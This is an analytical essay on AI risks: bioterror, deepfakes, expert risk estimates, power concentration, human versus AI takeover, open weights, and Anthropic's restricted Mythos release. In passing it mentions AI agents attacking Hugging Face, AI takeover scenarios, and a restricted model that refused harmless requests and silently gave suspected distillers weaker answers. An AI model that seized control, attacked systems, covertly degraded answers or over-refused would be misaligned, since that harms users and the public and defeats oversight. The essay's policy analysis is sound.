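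There are several layers of defence against bioterrorism. AI companies can filter dangerous questions and ban the people who ask them, but not if those people run an open-weight model on their own computers. An attacker also needs equipment and materials. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders, but the law doesn't require this everywhere. Prevention matters more for biology than for hacking, because a vaccine would take months to develop and distribute, whereas a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in an afternoon.

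### Deepfakes and fraud

A *deepfake* is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Faking photographs used to take a skilled editor, but AI lets anyone do it cheaply, and it can copy a voice from a short recording. Making deepfakes doesn't require a frontier model, so limiting the strongest AI to a few organizations would do little to prevent them.

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to the fraudsters, worth about $25 million in total.

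Losses like this are unusual, but the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 about crimes that involved AI, with total losses of about $893 million. This was around 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. The true figure could be higher, because many victims never report a crime or don't realise that the criminal used AI. But the $893 million also covers uses of AI other than deepfakes, such as writing convincing messages, and some of the victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway.

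Simple rules can protect companies quite well. If Arup had required the employee to ring the chief financial officer on a known number before sending money, the fraud would probably have failed. It is harder to protect people from callers who imitate a distressed grandchild at a police station.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes have probably harmed more people than any other misuse of AI covered here. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said someone had made or shared such images of them, or threatened to. The true share may be higher, because some victims never find out. In February 2026, UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

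In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and not every sexualised image showed a real person who objected. X restricted Grok's image feature after governments and the public protested. A company that controls a popular AI system can therefore do a lot of harm by being careless, but it can also stop much of that harm quickly.

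The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. According to the European Commission, the ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is too early to know how well it works. Regulators can use the ban against companies that offer such apps openly, but it will be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

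### Deepfakes and elections

The evidence that deepfakes change elections is much weaker. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won easily. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, and some journalists called it the first election that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that there isn't good evidence for this, and that Slovaks already had many reasons to distrust politicians and the media.

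Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined political uses of AI in elections around the world. Half of the 78 cases were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought people could usually have made something similar to the deceptive ones without AI at modest cost, for example by editing a real video misleadingly.

In an experiment reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed invented scandals about a politician to more than 5,000 Americans. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of the people who saw them, but fake audio and text convinced about the same share. People are therefore easy to fool, but deepfakes may not fool them much more often than other fake media do.

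These studies mostly cover elections up to 2024 and the technology of the time. Fake videos have become much better and cheaper since then. An experiment also can't show what would happen if a convincing fake appeared the night before a close election, too late for anyone to disprove it. Deepfakes can also make it easier for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, found that such denials worked against written reports of a scandal but not against videos.

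### Two different rankings

Biological attack has the highest worst case, but the least observed harm.

| Threat | Rank by largest plausible harm | Rank by harm already observed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 |
| Deepfakes | 3 | 1 |

A new virus could spread around the world without further effort from the attacker. The World Health Organization estimates that the covid pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, and an engineered virus could be worse. Cyberattacks can also spread by themselves. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, reached companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate. An attack on hospitals or power grids could kill many people, but engineers can usually restore computers. A deepfake could in theory start a war, but only if leaders acted on it without checking.

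Deepfakes rank first for observed harm because they have hurt millions of people and AI is clearly responsible for the images. Cyberattacks could overtake them if investigators knew more about how much AI contributes to ordinary cybercrime, which costs far more than deepfake fraud. AI-assisted biological attacks rank last because they have no known victims.

The ranking by observed harm is a poor guide to how bad the worst outcome could be. An AI-enabled coup would also come last, because nobody is known to have carried one out. Someone who takes bioterrorism seriously despite the lack of victims can't dismiss the risk from concentrated AI capability merely because it hasn't yet led to a dictatorship.

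## Which risk is likeliest, and which would be worst?

Experts on AI risk think power concentration is about as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 as weapons, cyberattacks or misaligned AI. Their estimates are too close together, and cover too many kinds of harm, to show which risk is most likely. Which risk would be worst depends largely on how long the damage would last.

### What 272 experts estimated

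The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The experts came from 37 countries. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to judge it by the most severe.

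The experts did this for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it a top concern |
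|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Not in the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could let an AI system cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident. The 17% figure for misalignment follows from the study's finding that mitigations would cut the risk by eight points, to 9%.

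For the last column, each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks. If they had all picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Power centralization came second, chosen by about nine fewer experts than weapons and cyberattacks.

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a chance that high as intolerable. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

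Mitigations reduced the estimate for power centralization by about 39%, compared with 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and 47% for misalignment. These differences are small, but one expert's comment suggests a reason for them, which is that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and antitrust law works slowly. The experts also thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, so limiting concentration would depend on the organisations that stand to gain from it.

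### Why the numbers don't give a ranking

The estimates for dangerous capabilities and power centralization differ by 3.5 percentage points. Judging by the intervals, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so a different sample of similar experts could easily have reversed the order. The intervals show only how much the average might vary between groups of experts, not whether the experts are right.

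The power centralization category includes unequal wealth, and the experts understood it in very different ways. One imagined something close to a dictatorship, in which three AI companies sold personal data to a government that used it for surveillance. Two others raised economic concerns that were further from dictatorship. One pointed out that ten companies, most of them in AI, made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and the other expected big companies to drive smaller AI developers out of business.

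The thresholds for a catastrophe are also far from equivalent. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. One expert noted that if a million programmers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, it would count as a catastrophe even if society was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

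"Catastrophe" covers very different outcomes in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The article opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", but an expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

The categories overlap too. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a coup that used hacked military robots might fit both of those and power centralization. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the estimates into one figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe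 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts never estimated that combined chance, and many might reject it.

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried, so comparing 18% with 21% partly compares how worried two groups of specialists are. The question about top concerns reduces this problem because everyone could choose from the whole list. Power centralization was a common choice there, so its high rating doesn't come only from a few specialists.

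But the whole panel may be more worried than other people who know about AI, because its members were AI risk specialists, some of whom nominated themselves. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk wasn't among the ten most common concerns in a separate survey of AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe that would kill about 800 million people.

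The experts' numbers also include harm that might happen without AI. In a comment on Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would change little, the experts may be associating AI with dangers that already exist. Criminals already do enormous damage with ordinary hacking, and politicians have dismantled democracies without AI.

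Finally, the survey is a year old. The experts answered before Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do and before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so they might give higher estimates for cyberattacks and misalignment today.

### Two estimates that measure different things

The 18% for power centralization can't be compared directly with the 23% chance of extreme concentration that nonplus estimated for Forethought's newsletter. The 23% is conditional on obedient superintelligence this century and concerns control of humanity's whole future. The 18% covers only the five years to 2030, isn't conditional on superintelligence, and includes economic harm that a later government could put right.

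Someone could believe both numbers without contradiction. They might think that AI is quite likely to cause $100 billion of harm through monopolies and inequality by 2030, and that a permanent dictatorship is very unlikely by then but will become more likely later in the century. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could also accept the 18% and consider the 23% irrelevant.

### Deaths, permanence and recovery

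When probabilities are this close, severity matters more. If one catastrophe is ten times as bad as another, it hardly matters whether its probability is 17% or 21%.

| Outcome | Possible deaths | How long it might last | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack | Usually few, but many if hospitals or power grids failed for long | Days to months | Very good |
| Engineered pandemic | Many millions | Years | Good, unless it destroyed civilisation |
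| Entrenched dictatorship | Few to many millions, depending on the ruler | Decades, or indefinitely with advanced AI | Poor if AI had replaced workers and soldiers |
| AI takeover | Few to everyone | Probably indefinitely | Very poor, and none after extinction |

A dictatorship that kills few people could do more harm than a deadly pandemic if it lasts long enough. Suppose a pandemic killed 100 million people who would each have lived another 30 years, a loss of 3 billion years of life. If a world dictatorship killed nobody but made life 10% worse for 8 billion people, the harm would be equivalent to losing 800 million years of life each year. The total would exceed the pandemic's in less than four years. If the dictatorship made life only 1% worse, that would take about 38 years.

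Some people reject this kind of arithmetic because they don't think any number of small losses can outweigh a death. They can still agree that duration matters, because a lasting dictatorship would have many more opportunities to kill people.

If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, its average lifetime in years is 1 divided by that chance. A regime with a 5% chance lasts 20 years on average, and one with a 0.1% chance lasts 1,000. AI that replaced workers, soldiers and even the ruler's successors could greatly reduce a regime's yearly chance of falling. Preserving ways to remove a ruler could therefore be extremely valuable, even if nobody could prevent the ruler from taking power.

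Extinction would be worse than dictatorship, because nobody would be left to recover. AI takeover could cause extinction, so its worst case is worse than that of human dictatorship. However, a human ruler could also start a war that killed everyone, and an AI system that took over might keep people alive. People who care mainly about those alive today will worry most about outcomes that kill a great many of them. People who give equal weight to future generations will worry most about anything permanent, so they will see entrenched dictatorship as much closer in severity to AI takeover.

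### Would human rule be worse than AI rule?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one, though he calls the piece a rough research note. Most people would probably disagree and prefer a human dictator to an AI one.

Davidson argues that evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that everyday life often still does. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI system far more closely than a society can monitor its citizens. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

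An AI system or person that took over would not be an average one. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment had gone badly wrong. We also know much less about the values future AI might have than about human values, so an AI system could turn out far worse than any person.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and the average person gets 0 while the average AI system gets 1. The standard deviation is 1 for people and 3 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI systems have better values on average.

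Davidson doesn't find this conclusive, because an AI system's willingness to seize power depends less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects laws and accepts human control. Developers might build a system that cares about people but doesn't accept human control, and it might take over and then treat people fairly well.

Human plotters may be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some could be sadistic or want revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely for AI. He also expects an AI system able to take over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could avoid many of them by following AI advice.

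Davidson raises a serious objection to his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks that a program scores automatically, such as writing software. This may teach it to finish quickly and use resources efficiently without teaching it to be kind. An AI with those drives could fill the future with productive activity that has almost no value to anyone. He suggests adding simulated colleagues and customers to the training and occasionally checking how the AI treats them.

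The attack on Hugging Face strengthens this objection, because it showed that a model can know what is ethical without caring enough to do it. Davidson's praise for the models of early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about models that might be able to take over.

A human ruler would also almost certainly want some other people to exist, if only for company or admiration, while an AI system might have no such need. In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people on the site had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter also complained that readers were treating "might be worse" as if it meant "will be worse in expectation".

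It seems right to say only that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. A vengeful dictator could be worse than an indifferent AI system that left people alone, but a vain, tolerant dictator would be much better than extinction. The argument gives good reason not to assume that human control is safe, but much weaker reason to prefer AI takeover, because it depends on guesses about AI systems that don't yet exist.

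### Could concentrated rule bring abundance?

Even an extremely selfish ruler with advanced AI might agree to make everyone rich, because it would cost the ruler very little. Suppose AI makes the world economy 100 times as large as today's, and the ruler shares out 5% of it equally. Each person would then have five times today's average income, and the ruler would keep the other 95%.

This scenario offers the best reason to think concentration might turn out fairly well. It is also the one in which people would be least likely to resist before it was too late. 80,000 Hours accepts that people could be well off under such a regime, but only "if the powerful chose to allow it".

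Generosity with money also wouldn't guarantee freedom. A ruler could give everyone a large house and forbid their religion.

### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much would be lost if a few people's values shaped the whole future. It concludes that the best number of people to hold power is roughly 10,000 to 1 million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate is very speculative and concerns a future in which people can settle other galaxies.

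In its simplest model, most people want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. A few people, the "bodhisattvas", have the right values and want to use those galaxies to do as much good as possible. A few "rivals" want to use them for something incompatible. The two groups divide the galaxies, so with *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B* ÷ (*B* + *R*) of its potential value.

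If very few people hold power, probably none of them will be bodhisattvas. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *n* people in power, the expected share of the potential value is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ⁿ).

| People in power | Expected share of potential value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

In this example, going from 25 people to 10,000 makes an enormous difference, but expanding from there to the whole world adds little. But Forethought estimates that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a tenth of the population, 25 people would do almost as well as everyone.

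If more people held power, they could also agree to pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared project a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects. Nobody would pay for the shared project alone, but if more than 1,000 people agreed to contribute a dollar each, every contributor would get more than a dollar's worth of benefit.

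Disagreement can improve people's values as well. A sole ruler might hear only from flatterers, including AI advisers trained to please. Having 10 to 100 equals who could argue back would solve much of this problem, provided they talked to one another. Some might also defend a rare moral view with an insight everyone else had missed.

Adding people is dangerous because one of them might want to destroy everything or threaten to do so. Forethought thinks it is fairly unlikely that one person could ever destroy everything. If one person could, adding people to the simple model would stop helping at around 10,000.

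These models leave out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge, so Forethought's author thinks the best number is probably higher than they suggest. The models also treat people in power as a random sample of humanity. Twenty-five colleagues who staged a coup together would probably have much more similar values than 25 strangers, so the loss could be even greater.

The exact figures are not very reliable, but comparing small and large groups is useful. If AI made a million shareholders extremely powerful, it would be very unfair to everyone else, but the shareholders would still disagree about a great deal. A coup by a handful of people would lose much more of that variety of views.

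All of this matters most if power is permanent. Under *lock-in*, later generations couldn't remove the people in charge or correct their mistakes.

### Different kinds of evidence

There are recorded incidents of both misuse and loss of control, and researchers can run experiments on how much AI helps with biology. For concentration, they can measure who owns chips and how far apart the leading models are. But judging whether a lead in AI would turn into lasting political control depends on reasoning about how people would behave and on comparisons with past rulers, who all needed soldiers and taxpayers.

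Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including misalignment and power centralization, than about risks like cybercrime. People can therefore be fairly confident that AI-assisted cyberattacks will continue, and much less confident about the chance of an AI-enabled coup. But weaker evidence makes an estimate more uncertain, not necessarily lower.

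The lack of any AI-enabled coup so far is hardly reassuring. If a country had gone ten years without a coup, that alone would only rule out a yearly risk above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). AI able to replace an army hasn't existed for even one year, so there is no track record from which to estimate the risk.

Waiting for incidents before acting would also give priority to risks that start small. Deepfakes harmed individuals before people feared they would swing elections, which gave governments time to respond. There would be no earlier case of a permanent dictatorship to learn from, and once one was established, it would be too late to respond. Failed plots might provide a warning, but companies and governments would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

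### Does concentration deserve priority because few people work on it?

80,000 Hours argues that concentration deserves more attention partly because it knows of only a few dozen people working on the AI-driven kind. The first people to work on a problem can often do the easiest and most useful things, so later arrivals add less.

If progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, the benefit of adding one more person is proportional to the problem's importance divided by that number. If 50 people worked on concentration and 1,000 on another equally important risk, an extra person would achieve 20 times as much by working on concentration. Concentration would still be the better choice if it were only a tenth as important as the other risk.

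That calculation depends on whom we count. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that judges, competition regulators, journalists and civil servants work on limiting power. If even 1,000 of them do work that would also stop an AI-enabled coup, concentration loses its advantage in the example. Some alignment researchers also help, because inspecting models for hidden aims could reveal secret loyalties. But a competition regulator may know nothing about secret loyalties, so parts of the problem can still be neglected.

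Another reason few people work on the risk of concentrated AI capability may be that it is hard to know what to do. 80,000 Hours says so little has been tried that nobody knows what works. If the problem can't be solved, an extra person achieves nothing, however few others are working on it. But 80,000 Hours also lists several promising measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, so extra work may still help.

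The number of people working on a risk is more useful for deciding where the next person should work than for ranking the risks. A thousand people might be far too few for misalignment, while 50 might be nearly enough for some parts of concentration. The number can also change quickly, and 80,000 Hours published its figures in September 2025, before Altman and Amodei made concentration a much more prominent topic.

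Extra effort could make the risk worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising ways to seize power could prompt people to try them, and that if people suspect each other of plotting, some may try to seize power first. It therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, and encourages direct work mainly from those well placed to do it. That advice supports recruiting a modest number of careful specialists, but not moving large numbers of people away from other AI risks.

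## Would spreading AI more widely trade concentration for misuse?

To some extent it would. If only one company has an AI that can find flaws in almost any software, criminals can't use it, but everyone else has to trust the company. Letting anyone download the AI removes the need for that trust but also gives criminals access. How bad the trade is depends mainly on whether wider access helps defenders as much as attackers.

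### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization. This is because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could have banned physics research, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the secret, as would scientists abroad. Police could have confiscated glass, but many cities would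 have been destroyed first.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

A weapon could destroy civilisation even if it took some effort to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. But if the same effort produced a virus that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

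He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure this is false. He was writing about technology in general, but the argument applies to AI if AI could teach almost anyone to make such a weapon.

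The risk of misuse is a strong reason to restrict access early. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Keeping a model's weights private and letting people use it over the internet is a similar arrangement.

But Bostrom considers restriction a stopgap, because other people will eventually make the same discovery. If mass destruction became easy, he thinks governments might have to watch everyone all the time. He imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI looking for suspicious behaviour and alerting human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

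A government with that system could find every protester as easily as every terrorist, so Bostrom's remedy for extreme misuse could produce extreme concentration of power. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides. He also describes dangers that restriction wouldn't remove. If a new weapon gave victory to whichever country struck first, two peaceful governments might still attack each other out of fear, even if nobody else had the weapon. His case for restriction is therefore most convincing for weapons that a single person could use and nobody could stop.

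### The case for openness

Open-source advocates reply that attackers will get strong AI anyway, so how well everyone else has prepared matters more. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions work only for a short time because other developers soon catch up. It recommends putting money and attention into fixing software faster and making systems harder to attack instead. It criticizes the US government for tightening control over AI models while proposing to cut $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency.

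Wide access also gives AI to people who understand what needs defending. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A hospital could use one to check its equipment without sending patient records to an AI company. Researchers can examine the model's parameters, which some safety research requires. People can also adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect, and no supplier can cut off users' access.

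Z.AI, which wrote that framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, has a commercial interest in openness because it develops open models. But the framework also describes the risks of open release at length.

Defenders have an advantage in numbers. Suppose 10,000 defenders and ten attackers have equally good AI, and each of them is equally likely to find a given flaw first. The defenders will find it first about 99.9% of the time (10,000 ÷ 10,010). But if there are 1,000 flaws, the attackers will find about one of them first, on average, and that may be enough for a successful attack.

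Defences would have to keep up with engineered biological viruses as well as hackers, and the viruses are harder to defend against. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If they had a 90% chance of keeping up with each of five independent threats, they would have a 59% chance of keeping up with all five.

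It would help if developers could release models that were good at defending software but contained little information about biological viruses. They may be able to remove some knowledge of biology, but Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from the same general abilities that make a model useful.

### One holder or a thousand?

A toy model makes the trade easier to see. All of its numbers are invented.

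Suppose 1,000 organisations hold AI that could cause a disaster, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only one organisation holds the AI, that chance falls to 0.1%, but nobody else can easily resist the holder, so suppose it also has a 5% chance each year of abusing its power.

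These numbers seem to favour a single holder, but small changes can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Many holders: chance of a disaster in a year | One holder: chance of abuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 63% | 5% |
| Defences stop 95% of disasters | 4.9% | 5% |
| Defences stop 99% of disasters | 1.0% | 5% |
| Either all 1,000 holders cause a disaster or none does | 0.1% | 5% |
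| 50 holders instead of 1,000 | 4.9% | 5% |

Defence makes the most obvious difference. Wide access becomes the safer choice if it lets people stop more than about 95% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. Stopping that many may be realistic for attacks on well-run computer systems, but it is hard to imagine for an engineered pandemic.

The fourth row assumes that all the holders behave alike, perhaps because they run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw. Disasters then happen in only one year in 1,000, but 1,000 happen at once, so the average is still one a year. This would be worse than disasters spread over the years if the world could cope with one but not with hundreds together. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open-weight model could spread this way to every product built on it. Terrorists are less likely to act in unison, though one attack may inspire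 others.

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. Suppose a thousand holders of powerful AI would cause one disaster a year on average, while a single holder would abuse its power once in 20 years. The single holder is then worse only if its abuse does more than 20 times as much harm as a typical disaster. A dictatorship could easily do that much more harm than a ransomware attack on a hospital, but it might not do that much more than a pandemic that kills millions.

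Permanent rule can also reverse the result. Suppose each disaster does one unit of harm, and abusive rule does two units for every year it lasts. If the ruler always lost power after a year, a single holder would cause an average of 0.1 units of harm a year, a tenth as much as 1,000 holders. But if nobody could remove the ruler, there would be a 51% chance that someone had seized power by the fourteenth year (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The average harm that year would be slightly more than the one unit caused by 1,000 holders, and it would keep growing.

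There are also options between one holder and 1,000. Fifty holders would have about the same yearly chance of causing a disaster as a single holder has of abusing its power, and they could restrain one another. This assumes that they control the AI themselves. If one company owned it and could cut off the other 49 holders, those 49 would be much less able to restrain the owner.

### Who got Mythos?

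Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried models like Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, and wanted companies that run critical systems to strengthen their defences first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

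In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, and thought some might release them without good safeguards.

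### Did the head start help?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, including 400 serious ones. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and most of the details were still secret, but Mozilla's fixes are strong evidence that the programme made widely used software safer.

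Volunteers who maintain open-source software found it harder to keep up. Anthropic also used its models to search this software for flaws, and several maintainers asked it to report them more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. The true share may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

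If AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag was right, people may by then have been able to download a model similar to Mythos Preview. The head start was therefore probably too short for much open-source software. Still, releasing the model sooner would have given it to attackers when even fewer flaws had been fixed. The short head start suggests that defenders needed more people to write and install fixes as much as they needed better AI.

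The search also left Anthropic with a list of 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found by November. The company had not yet told maintainers about roughly 33,000 of them, because people have to check the findings first. Some will be false alarms, but outside specialists had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Anyone who stole the list, or misused it from inside the company, would have thousands of possible ways into other people's computers. Restricting a dangerous model can therefore leave its owner holding knowledge of many undisclosed flaws as well as the model itself.

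### Who chose the defenders?

Critics of Project Glasswing mostly accept that Anthropic had good reasons for holding Mythos back. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us* (2026) calls the decision evidence of seriousness, but objects that a private company was deciding alone which systems to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in that choice.

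Fifty large organisations also can't replace the knowledge of thousands of specialists. Mythos probably works better on widely used software, which was common in its training data, than on medical devices, factory controls or the systems of regional banks. An attacker who understands one of those systems could supply the missing knowledge. Schneier on Security therefore recommends giving access to academic researchers and specialists in neglected fields. Anthropic met part of this objection in June by adding power, water and healthcare organisations, though it still chose which ones to add.

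Schneier on Security also complained in April that outsiders couldn't tell how often Mythos raised false alarms. The 94% confirmation rate is reassuring, but the specialists didn't review a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. The partners' advantage may also have been smaller than it seemed, since the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone could use.

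*Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) objects that Anthropic turned to a handpicked group, and argues that workers and watchdogs should be included too. A watchdog couldn't fix Apple's software, but it might ask why the group included one country's banks and not another's. The choice also has commercial effects, since a small cloud company outside the programme had to defend itself with weaker AI than Amazon's.

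On June 9, the public got a restricted version called Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos but routed questions about sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that it refused harmless requests, according to Wright (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*. "Permanent underclass" refers to a fear that ordinary people will be stuck with weaker AI forever.

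Fable 5's safeguard against distillation, which means using it to train another model, deserved more criticism than its other safeguards. According to the Stimson Center, when the system flagged suspected distillation, it gave the user the weaker model's answers without notice. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology mainly protect the public, but a safeguard against distillation also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a restriction serves, especially if they don't know it exists.

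The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less well-meaning companies will follow the precedent. Anthropic continued the restriction when it introduced a later version, Mythos 5.1, again limiting access to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

### What open weights share

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't raise the price or hand over their conversations to the police. These limits help protect people from a company or government that abuses its control of AI.

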